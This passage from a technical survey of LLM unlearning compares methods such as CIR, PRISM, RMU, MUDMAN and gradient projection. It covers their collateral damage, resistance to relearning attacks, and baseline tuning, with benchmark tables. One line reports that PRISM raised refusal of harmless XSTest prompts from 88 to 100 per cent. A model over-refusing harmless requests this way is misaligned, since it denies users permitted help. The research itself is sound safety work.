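Sondej and Yang's method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), most directly supports the view that selective updates last longer. A linear layer's gradient is the product of the output error δ and the input x. CIR removes the components common across many texts from both, then multiplies what remains to get the update. For each feed-forward matrix it trains, it removes the average vector and the leading principal components (24 for the inputs and 36 for the output errors). It recomputes the average and the components after every pass through the forget data.

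Like the null-space methods, CIR prevents the layer's response from changing along chosen input directions. KUDA and UUE take those directions from a retain set, but CIR works best when it takes them from the forget text. It can therefore protect the grammar and general vocabulary that the forget text shares with other text, even if no retain example contains them. This avoids part of the coverage problem, though a rare ability that overlaps with the forgotten facts would still be unprotected.

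A comparison on WMDP's computer-security questions isolates the effect of the filter. Every version used Llama-3.1-8B, had no retain training and stopped at 0.5 per cent disruption. Circuit Breakers is an earlier method whose loss turns the model's internal representations of forget text away from the original ones. The figures are accuracy after retraining on other facts; random guessing would score 25 per cent.

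| Version | Layers 6–12 | Range over four other groups of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers loss | 57.2 | 55.2–57.3 |
| Same loss with CIR | 43.7 | 51.0–52.9 |
| CIR with a loss on feed-forward outputs | 37.4 | 41.0–48.2 |

With the same loss and the same limit on damage, filtering the update made more of the forgetting last. The effect ranged from 3.6 points in layers 18–24 to 13.5 points in layers 6–12. Boglioni and colleagues' finding that accurate localisation reduced recovery after fine-tuning is consistent with this result.

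Sondej and Yang's headline figures are less informative. They report that, after retraining, CIR lowered accuracy on the biology questions 80 times as much as the best baseline did, while disrupting general text one-thirtieth as much. Accuracy can fall by at most 75 points before it reaches chance, so the baseline's lasting reduction must have been less than one point, and almost any successful method would have a high ratio to it.

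They also compared 50 unlearning runs and found that forgetting survived retraining if it was achieved before the retain loss had risen by 0.1 per cent. Retraining could usually reverse later forgetting. They chose the 0.1 per cent threshold by trial and error as the highest at which this pattern held, so it may not carry over to other models or retain sets. Allowing CIR to raise the retain loss by 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent produced little extra lasting forgetting.

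Sondej and Yang use the threshold to explain Deeb and Roger's results, saying that Deeb and Roger allowed a 5 per cent rise in retain loss. Deeb and Roger actually allowed a 5 per cent fall in retain accuracy. The explanation is plausible, but the numbers do not establish it because the two measures are not interchangeable.

The final tests cover 112 biology questions and 165 computer-security questions. CIR relies on the assumption that representations common across training texts are harmless. This assumption suits individual facts, but Sondej and Yang note that it would not suit a tendency such as deceptiveness, because its representations may appear across many training texts and CIR would then protect them.

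### Dual-space smoothness

PRISM, the method in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, combines projection with two kinds of robustness training. The first uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal representations, and moves the representations of forget text well inside the region the probe classes as harmless. The second is sharpness-aware training, which adds a penalty proportional to the length of the forget gradient. This makes the forget objective flatter around the final parameters, so small relearning steps should have less effect. PRISM then projects the resulting gradient against g_r.

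The ablation on MUSE's Harry Potter novels removes each part in turn. Every version scored zero on both verbatim recall and knowledge of the forget set immediately after unlearning. The table shows what returned after 100 relearning steps on text from that set.

| Version | Retained knowledge before relearning | Verbatim recall after | Forget-set knowledge after | Retained knowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
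| Full PRISM | 49.6 | 6.8 | 33.0 | 63.2 |
| Without probe training | 36.5 | 11.1 | 41.0 | 62.5 |
| Without sharpness-aware training | 45.6 | 16.7 | 32.3 | 60.5 |
| Without projection | 32.6 | 15.7 | 29.1 | 58.4 |

Projection raised retention by 17 points before relearning. It also more than halved the verbatim recall that returned after relearning, but slightly more knowledge of the novels came back with projection than without it. All four versions ended with knowledge scores above 28.9, the score Zhang and colleagues report for a model retrained without the novels.

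Retained knowledge rose during relearning in every version, so training on the novels repaired collateral damage. If that repair had also restored the forgotten knowledge, the version without projection should have recovered the most, because it began with the most damage. It recovered the least knowledge but a good deal of verbatim text, so the results only partially support the repair argument.

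Relearning on the forget set also teaches the model the material from scratch, which is Deeb and Roger's objection to tests of this kind. PRISM's results don't include the same relearning test on a model retrained without the forget set, which would show how much a model learns when it has no hidden knowledge to recover. PRISM's advantage was smaller when relearning used only 100 examples. Its verbatim recall returned to 13.3, compared with 17.5 for NPO with a retain loss, but its knowledge score returned to 37.5, compared with 32.3 for NPO.

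Part of PRISM's resistance to adversarial prompts may come from broader refusal. On XSTest, where a lower refusal rate is better, the rate rose from 88 to 100 per cent.

### A null-space adapter under relearning

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) tests whether a model can relearn hazardous knowledge after unlearning with null-space projection. The method trains a low-rank adapter by gradient ascent on hazardous text and blocks the adapter's response to the main input directions of closely related harmless questions. On Qwen3.5-4B, none of the lost accuracy on WMDP's computer-security questions returned during 100 steps of further training on hazardous text. With an unprojected adapter, half of it returned within 30 steps.

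The result is weaker than it looks because there was little accuracy to recover. The projected adapter had lowered accuracy only from 49.3 to 48.0 per cent, a difference of about 26 questions out of 1,987, and the sampling error of a single score is about 1.1 points. The unprojected adapter had lowered it to 47.3 per cent, and 100 steps of further training raised it to 49.8, a recovery of only about 2.6 points.

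Unlearning with the adapter reduced Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with hazardous requests from 17.9 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Compliance rose again to 15.8 per cent when a related harmless question and answer preceded the request. SmolLM3-3B almost never refused hazardous requests before or after unlearning. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers a model towards refusals it can already produce and leaves the hazardous facts in place.

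Granite-4.2-3B's accuracy on the hazardous questions fell substantially, from 38.4 to 28.1 per cent, but its MMLU accuracy also fell, from 52.4 to 32.3 per cent. None of the four models lost much hazardous knowledge while keeping its general ability intact.

Ronchetti also built a projector from an empirical Fisher matrix, computed from gradients with respect to layer inputs, but ran all the unlearning experiments with the version based on inputs alone. CIR and PRISM use no Fisher scores either, so these tests don't show whether a Fisher penalty makes forgetting last.

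Belieni and colleagues report forgetting and utility scores for COP, but these cannot show whether the knowledge is gone. COP's theorem cannot show this either, because earlier outputs can stay unchanged whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed. Belieni and colleagues point out that O³ and CURaTE leave the targeted information in the base weights by design, since both rely on a detector to intercept relevant questions.

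### What membership inference adds

Membership inference, the attack behind MUSE's privacy-leakage score, tests whether a text was in the training data and can find traces that extraction tests miss. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a model unlearned with gradient difference reproduced none of the Harry Potter text and scored 2.9 for knowledge of it. Its privacy leakage was −56.5, compared with −57.5 for the original model and an ideal of zero, so the forget text was still about as recognisable as training data as before unlearning.

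Deeb and Roger stress that a membership inference attack tests whether a model was trained on a particular text, not whether it knows a fact. A model could appear never to have seen an article and still know what it reports, because other articles report the same thing. The test may suit a privacy request about a specific document, but it provides little evidence about whether someone could misuse hazardous knowledge.

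The privacy leakage score also does not predict what forgotten knowledge will return. When Zhang and colleagues rounded the same Harry Potter model to 4 bits, its score moved closer to the ideal, from −56.5 to −35.2, even though verbatim recall rose from 0.0 to 17.9. On the news articles, NPO with a retain loss scored 107.2 at full precision, which suggests too much forgetting. After rounding, it scored −99.8, the same as the original model.

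Low extraction scores have a similar limit. They measure how easily the current weights produce a text from a particular starting point, so knowledge that is suppressed but still stored can also score low. The jump in verbatim recall from 0.4 to 66.0 under NPO with a retain loss happened without any training. Even at full precision, the knowledge may still be accessible from another starting point, such as a prompt in another language. Sondej and Yang found that an update against the English sentence about Paris carried over to the German version at 54 per cent of its strength but to the Portuguese at only 4 per cent, so an extraction test in English would miss most of what remained.

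## Comparison with other ways of restricting updates

Many unlearning methods limit collateral damage without projection or Fisher information, by constraining the model's outputs, how far its weights move, the rank of the change or which layers are trained. These simpler restrictions are the natural baselines for projection and Fisher penalties.

### Retain losses and KL penalties

*GUARD* lists joint training on retain data and KL minimisation among the usual additions to a forget objective. Both constrain the model's outputs on a sample of retained text.

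For a single step, adding a retain loss with weight α gives the same update as projecting against one gradient if α equals κ, the multiple of g_r that projection adds. In the three-parameter example, κ is 0.5. With α = 1, the step raises the retain loss by 0.26 and makes forget progress of 1.7, while projection raises the retain loss by 0.45 and makes forget progress of 1.8.

The gap between α and κ can grow during a run. If the forget gradient becomes ten times as long at the same angle, κ grows tenfold, so a fixed α becomes ten times smaller relative to κ. Reisizadeh and colleagues found signs of this problem when a model unlearned MUSE's news articles using NPO with a retain weight of 1. The combined step kept switching between favouring the forget objective and favouring the retain loss, and weights of 0.5, 1.5 and 2 gave similar results. Their method, BLUR, also uses a weighted sum of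 the two gradients, but it recalculates the weights at every step. NGDiff, an earlier method, also adjusts the balance during training, by normalising the gradients.

A KL penalty preserves the original model's behaviour on retain prompts, including its mistakes, whereas a retain loss can also teach the model more of the retain text. The penalty requires the original model's outputs throughout training. This usually means keeping a second copy of the model, but a method that trains only an adapter can get those outputs by switching the adapter off.

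### L2 penalties

An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)|Δθ|² to the forget objective, where Δθ is the total change from the original weights. This is a Fisher penalty with every weight's score set to 1. It therefore needs no retain data, but it penalises harmless changes as strongly as harmful ones.

In the first step, an L2 penalty only shortens the update, and in the three-parameter example a shortened plain step did more harm than a step with the Fisher penalty at equal forget progress. Comparing the two penalties on a language model would most directly test whether Fisher scores are useful, but neither SUV's ablation nor the experiments by Reisizadeh and colleagues include an L2 penalty.

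### Low-rank adapters and layer restriction

A rank-8 adapter for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 65,536 trainable parameters, compared with about 17 million in the full weight matrix. It can change the layer's response along at most eight input directions, so any input perpendicular to all of them produces the same output as before.

Null-space projection offers a similar guarantee, but it uses the retain data to determine which directions to protect. With an ordinary adapter, the forget objective helps determine which directions change, and these may be the ones the model uses most on retained text. The adapter's rank also does not limit the size of the change. Shankar and colleagues credit adapters and localised editing with better stability and precision, but the LoKU experiments show that training all the parameters sometimes preserves more ability.

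Another simple restriction is to freeze most layers. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) combines this with a loss on the model's internal activations. Let M(x) be the activations at a chosen layer for text x, and M₀(x) the original model's activations at that layer. RMU minimises two terms.

- On forget text, |M(x) − cu|² pushes the activations towards a fixed random direction u, scaled by a constant c.
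- On retain text, |M(x) − M₀(x)|² keeps the activations close to their original values, with a weight that the operator sets.

Because both loss terms depend only on activations at the chosen layer, later layers have zero gradient and stay unchanged. Li and colleagues' original version trains only that layer and the two before it. The later layers still receive disrupted activations on forget text, which is why the model can no longer answer correctly on that material.

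Restricting updates to certain layers does not by itself protect retained text, since all text passes through the trained layers. The protection comes from the second term of RMU's loss. *Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a soft loss term that gives no guarantee by construction. The term also covers only the retain text in the sample, which is consistent with RMU's failures on harmless questions that contain or follow hazardous terms.

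### Disruption masking

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) describes a method that filters the forget gradient one parameter at a time (disruption masking). The method also uses meta-learning, which here means unlearning against a simulated relearning attack.

1. Copy the model and train the copy on the forget set, which revives knowledge that unlearning has only made dormant.
2. Compute the forget gradient on the copy.
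3. Set to zero every entry whose sign differs from that of the retain gradient.
4. Scale the result to a fixed length and use it to update the main model.

The paper hypothesises that ordinary unlearning stalls because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, cannot locate dormant knowledge. The copy reactivates this knowledge.

With a forget gradient of (3, −1, 3) and a new retain gradient of (1, 2, −1), only the first entries agree in sign, so masking leaves (3, 0, 0). Before rescaling, a step at a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the retain loss by 0.30 to first order and makes forget progress of 0.9. Projection gives about (3.33, −0.33, 2.67). A step along it at the same learning rate leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order and makes forget progress of 1.83.

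Masking therefore gives up more forgetting than projection, but an inaccurate retain gradient is less likely to turn a fall in retain loss into a rise. If the signs of the two gradients are unrelated, masking removes about half of the entries and half of the first-order forget progress, while projection removes almost nothing because the gradients are nearly perpendicular. Masking's greater tolerance of errors in the retain gradient may explain why it resisted relearning better than projection in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*. SAGO uses the same sign test but fills the conflicting entries with the retain gradient instead of zeros.

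According to the progress report, MUDMAN outperformed TAR, an earlier method that also trains against relearning, by 40 per cent. In the comments, a reader questioned the small drop in accuracy on WMDP. The author agreed that the drop was underwhelming and suggested that the method was still not selective enough and that the biology text used for unlearning overlapped little with the benchmark's questions.

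### Sharpness-aware training

Sharpness-aware training looks for a forgotten state that survives small changes to the weights. It minimises the worst value of the forget objective within a distance ρ of the current parameters:

min over θ of max over |ε| ≤ ρ of L_f(θ + ε)

In practice, each step first moves the parameters a distance ρ along g_f, the direction in which the forget objective rises fastest. It then computes the gradient there, returns to the starting point and applies that gradient. To first order, the worst value of the forget objective within distance ρ is L_f + ρ|g_f|. The gradient-length penalty in PRISM, the method in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, comes from this approximation. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies the technique to false descriptions by models that process images and text, and relates it to adversarial training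 against altered inputs.

*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) compared several ways of smoothing the forget objective and found that sharpness-aware training was particularly effective against relearning and also made the unlearned models harder to jailbreak with adversarial prompts. The technique does not itself protect retained knowledge, so it needs a retain loss, projection or another constraint alongside it.

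### A contrast with inference-time methods

Some methods avoid harmful weight updates by leaving the weights unchanged. Nullify, by Zhai and colleagues, adds a correction to the model's internal activations while the model reads a prompt. A null-space projector makes the correction almost zero on recorded retain prompts, and the rest of the formula pushes forget prompts towards an "I don't know" response. Zhai and colleagues argue that the conflict between forgetting and utility comes from editing shared parameters and is not intrinsic to unlearning. But the original weights still contain the forgotten content, and anyone who has them can run the model without the correction.

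### What each restriction requires and guarantees

The table compares the restrictions on weight updates. The memory and computation are in addition to those of plain unlearning.

| Restriction | Data needed | Extra memory and computation | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain loss | Retain text throughout | A retain gradient at each step | None | Forget gradient overwhelms a fixed weight |
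| KL penalty | Retain prompts throughout | A retain gradient and the original model's outputs | None | Outputs change on prompts outside the sample |
| L2 penalty | None | A copy of the original weights | None | Restrains useful and harmful changes equally |
| Low-rank adapter | None | Less than full training | Limited rank of each weight change | Large changes along widely used directions |
| RMU | Retain text throughout | Original activations, but few trained layers | Later layers keep their weights | Harmless prompts with hazardous terms |
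| Disruption masking | Retain text throughout | A retain gradient; MUDMAN also trains a copy of the model | Average retain loss does not rise to first order | Blocks much of the forget gradient |
| Sharpness-aware training | None | A second forget gradient at each step | None for retained knowledge | Collateral damage without another constraint |
| Single-gradient projection | Retain text throughout | A retain gradient at each step | Average retain loss does not rise to first order | Curvature, noise and conflicts hidden by the average |
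| Subspace projection | Varied retain examples | One stored direction per protected gradient | Each protected loss stays constant to first order | Too few directions left for forgetting |
| Fisher penalty | Retain data once | Original weights and one score per weight | None | Outdated scores and free movement in flat directions |

The first-order guarantees depend on accurate retain gradients and an optimiser that preserves the constraint, and they cover only retained data. Belieni and colleagues point out that projecting away from retain gradients does not protect earlier deletions.

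The amount of memory projection needs depends on the implementation. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier method called Gradient Direction Rectification stores gradients across whole passes through the data, which takes a lot of memory for an LLM. GRU keeps one running average instead.

### Head-to-head results

Wang and colleagues' experiments with GRU include the most direct comparison of projection, a retain loss and a KL penalty. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU, with NPO as the forget objective and forget quality on a logarithmic scale.

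| Restriction added to NPO | Utility, 5% set | Forget quality, 5% set | Utility, 10% set | Forget quality, 10% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | −10.9 | 0.288 | −8.7 |
| KL penalty | 0.509 | −10.4 | 0.311 | −9.4 |
| Retain loss | 0.526 | −11.9 | 0.475 | −12.6 |
| Projection | 0.541 | −10.0 | 0.457 | −2.5 |
| KL penalty and projection | 0.559 | −10.4 | 0.448 | −2.1 |
| Retain loss and projection | 0.567 | −8.2 | 0.500 | −2.9 |

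The KL penalty had little effect by itself. On the 10 per cent set, the retain loss and projection preserved similar utility, but projection brought the model much closer to the reference model. The smaller Phi-1.5 showed the same pattern. The retain loss gave a utility of 0.403 and a forget quality of −19.8, while projection gave 0.371 and −3.2. On the 5 per cent set with Llama-2-7B, all the restrictions gave fairly similar results.

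Projection had an advantage in tuning. Wang and colleagues tried 12 values for GRU's averaging parameter and seven for its cap on gradient length. They report no similar search for the weight of the retain loss, which they say is typically 1. A better weight might have narrowed the gap in forget quality.

Reisizadeh and colleagues compared fixed weights with NGDiff and BLUR on WMDP, using Zephyr-7B. BLUR removes any component of the retain gradient that lies along the forget gradient, which is the reverse of GRU's projection. The scores are percentages.

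| Losses | Way of combining them | Biology questions | Computer-security questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| NPO | Fixed weight | 42.5 | 28.3 | 40.0 |
| NPO | BLUR | 27.6 | 26.5 | 48.4 |
| RMU | Fixed weight | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| RMU | NGDiff | 35.6 | 26.8 | 57.4 |
| RMU | BLUR | 26.9 | 26.6 | 57.0 |

The choice of losses affected MMLU more than the way of combining them. RMU with a fixed weight scored about nine points higher on MMLU than NPO with BLUR. BLUR still improved RMU's unlearning, lowering accuracy on the biology questions by a further four points with almost no drop in MMLU.

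On MUSE's news articles, BLUR raised NPO's score on retained knowledge from 37.5 to 46.7 and lowered its score on forgotten knowledge from 43.9 to 29.0. NGDiff scored 41.8 on retained knowledge and 35.7 on forgotten knowledge. When the NPO and BLUR models were then trained on 600 forget examples, their scores on forgotten knowledge rose to 57.6 and 50.3, both far above the retrained model's 33.1. BLUR was therefore more resistant to this relearning attack, but most of the forgotten knowledge returned.

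Comparisons between kinds of projection are rarer. In the appendix to their paper on GU, Zhou and colleagues discuss seven earlier projection methods, including OrthoGrad, UNO and FG-OrIU, but they ran none of them as LLM baselines because the methods suited different tasks or would have been too demanding to run at that scale.

### Smaller updates can look like better ones

Projection and penalties usually shorten the update as well as changing its direction. If φ is the angle between conflicting forget and retain gradients, the projected gradient is sin φ times as long as the original. Shortening a step by 10 per cent reduces first-order forget progress by 10 per cent but reduces the harm to retained knowledge from curvature by 19 per cent, because this harm grows with the square of the step length. Any restriction that shortens the update can therefore appear to protect retained knowledge,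 even if it does not improve the update's direction.

Capping the gradient's length is one possible control for step size. On TOFU's 5 per cent set, NPO with only GRU's cap had a utility of 0.497, compared with 0.537 for NPO with full GRU. This suggests that the gradient's direction matters. However, the cap is an imperfect control because Wang and colleagues used AdamW, whose rescaling largely cancels a uniform reduction in length. Lowering the learning rate would be a more reliable way to shorten the steps.

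Their blending experiment is a stronger test, because mixing the unlearned weights with the original ones shrinks the total change without altering its direction. On the 10 per cent forget set, with Phi-1.5 held at 85 per cent of its original utility, adding GRU improved log forget quality from −35.3 to −20.8 for gradient ascent and from −31.9 to −15.2 for NPO. GRU's benefit in these runs was therefore not simply the result of a smaller change. But neither baseline had a retain loss, so the experiment does not show that projection works better than a well-tuned retain loss.

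*FIRM*, which uses Fisher scores to merge updates from several data holders, includes a careful control. This uniform baseline adds the average forget update to the retain update and multiplies the sum by a constant γ, with no Fisher weighting, masking or projection. *FIRM* reports 17 settings of its own method and 33 of the baseline, so the baseline had more chances to produce a good result.

The comparison then covers a range of forgetting levels by setting successive limits on hazardous-biology accuracy and taking the highest MMLU score among the runs that meet each limit. It does the same for computer-security accuracy. Averaged over the common range, the full method led by 1.3 MMLU points at equal biology accuracy and by 2.3 at equal computer-security accuracy. *FIRM* attributes this gain to the combined design rather than to Fisher weighting alone. It did not measure variation across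 random seeds.

The corresponding control for PerTA multiplies the whole task vector by one constant. Cai and colleagues argue that this is suboptimal because the relation between the task vector and the retain gradient varies across parameters. SalUn and WAGLE, which select the weights to train, also need a similar control because training fewer weights itself limits the change.

### Tuning the baselines

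Differences between implementations of the same baseline can be larger than the improvements that papers report. Wang and colleagues measured an MMLU score of 41 for RMU on Zephyr-7B, which rose to 44 with GRU, while Reisizadeh and colleagues report 57.1 for RMU without projection. Wang and colleagues had reduced α, the weight on the retain term in the original RMU method, from 1,200 to 100 to make training stable. This probably explains much of RMU's poor retention in their results.

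Results for NPO with a retain loss vary just as much. On MUSE's Harry Potter novels, it scored 31.8 for retained knowledge in Reisizadeh and colleagues' experiments and 58.6 in Zhang and colleagues' quantisation study, although the original model had the same scores in both. BLUR scored 52.7, well above the first NPO result but below the second. However, the NPO model in Zhang and colleagues' study forgot less, scoring 13.4 on knowledge of the novels, while BLUR and the other NPO model scored zero.

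Using the same learning rate for every method does not make a comparison fair. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared RMU with KL minimisation on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which handles images and text. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, RMU performed clearly better and KL minimisation seemed to have no effect. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, KL minimisation performed much better than RMU. When each method was tuned separately, gradient difference achieved the best overall balance. According to the paper, this sensitivity is probably greater for multimodal models than for text-only ones.

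Some recent work on text models tunes its baselines more thoroughly. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tuned the learning rate and then the retain weight of nine methods, including gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU. The search used one topic, the Challenger disaster, and among runs with high retention it favoured those that left less than 4 per cent of the targeted knowledge. None of the nine methods uses gradient projection or a Fisher penalty.

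*Learning What to Forget* (2026) tuned each method separately on each benchmark with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try. One final evaluation cost about $180 in fees for the models that graded the answers, so the search used a cheaper measure.

The tuning score can favour one kind of method. Dorna and colleagues consider it acceptable to tune on the forget set, since unlearning has to work on those particular examples. They tuned with the harmonic mean of memorisation and utility scores, leaving out privacy scores because these require a retrained model. The resulting score does not penalise excessive forgetting, which is why gradient difference ranks first under it.

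Researchers also have to decide what to hold constant when comparing methods. The MUDMAN experiments allowed MMLU to fall by at most one percentage point, so that forgetting could be compared at a similar level of damage. Sondej and Yang used a similar limit to test CIR, while Xiao and colleagues matched forgetting as closely as they could and compared retention. In the comments on *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, the author was unsure whether to fix computation, damage or forgetting, but found a small damage limit with no retain training most useful for developing new methods. *FIRM* reports the whole trade-off curve, which avoids choosing a single level.

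### When a retain loss may be enough

A tuned retain loss is the sensible starting point when representative retain data is available throughout training and the forget objective weakens as forgetting succeeds. Projecting against a single gradient adds little if a fixed weight on the retain loss stays close to the right value.

Results from different papers support this view. On WMDP, Wang and colleagues' NPO with a retain loss scored 27.1 on the biology questions and 47.2 on MMLU, almost the same as BLUR's 27.6 and 48.4. BLUR did better on the computer-security questions, scoring 26.5 compared with 34.9 (lower is better). RMU with a suitable retain weight preserved nearly all of the model's MMLU score without any projection.

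Sometimes a constraint on updates mainly saves time. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* acknowledges that a smaller learning rate for forgetting would let retain training repair more of the damage as it occurs, though not all of it, and would make the run much longer. Disruption masking might then reach the same forgetting with the same damage, using less computation.

A constraint helps more when the forget gradient can grow without limit. On TOFU's 10 per cent set, for example, adding GRU to gradient difference preserved much more extra utility than adding it to NPO with a retain loss. Subspace and null-space projection can also protect individual examples whose gradients cancel out in the average, which reweighting the average retain loss cannot do.

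Fisher and L2 penalties are most useful when the retain data is no longer available during unlearning. If the data is still available, a retain loss can measure the damage as it happens, so either penalty is worth using only if it improves on that loss.
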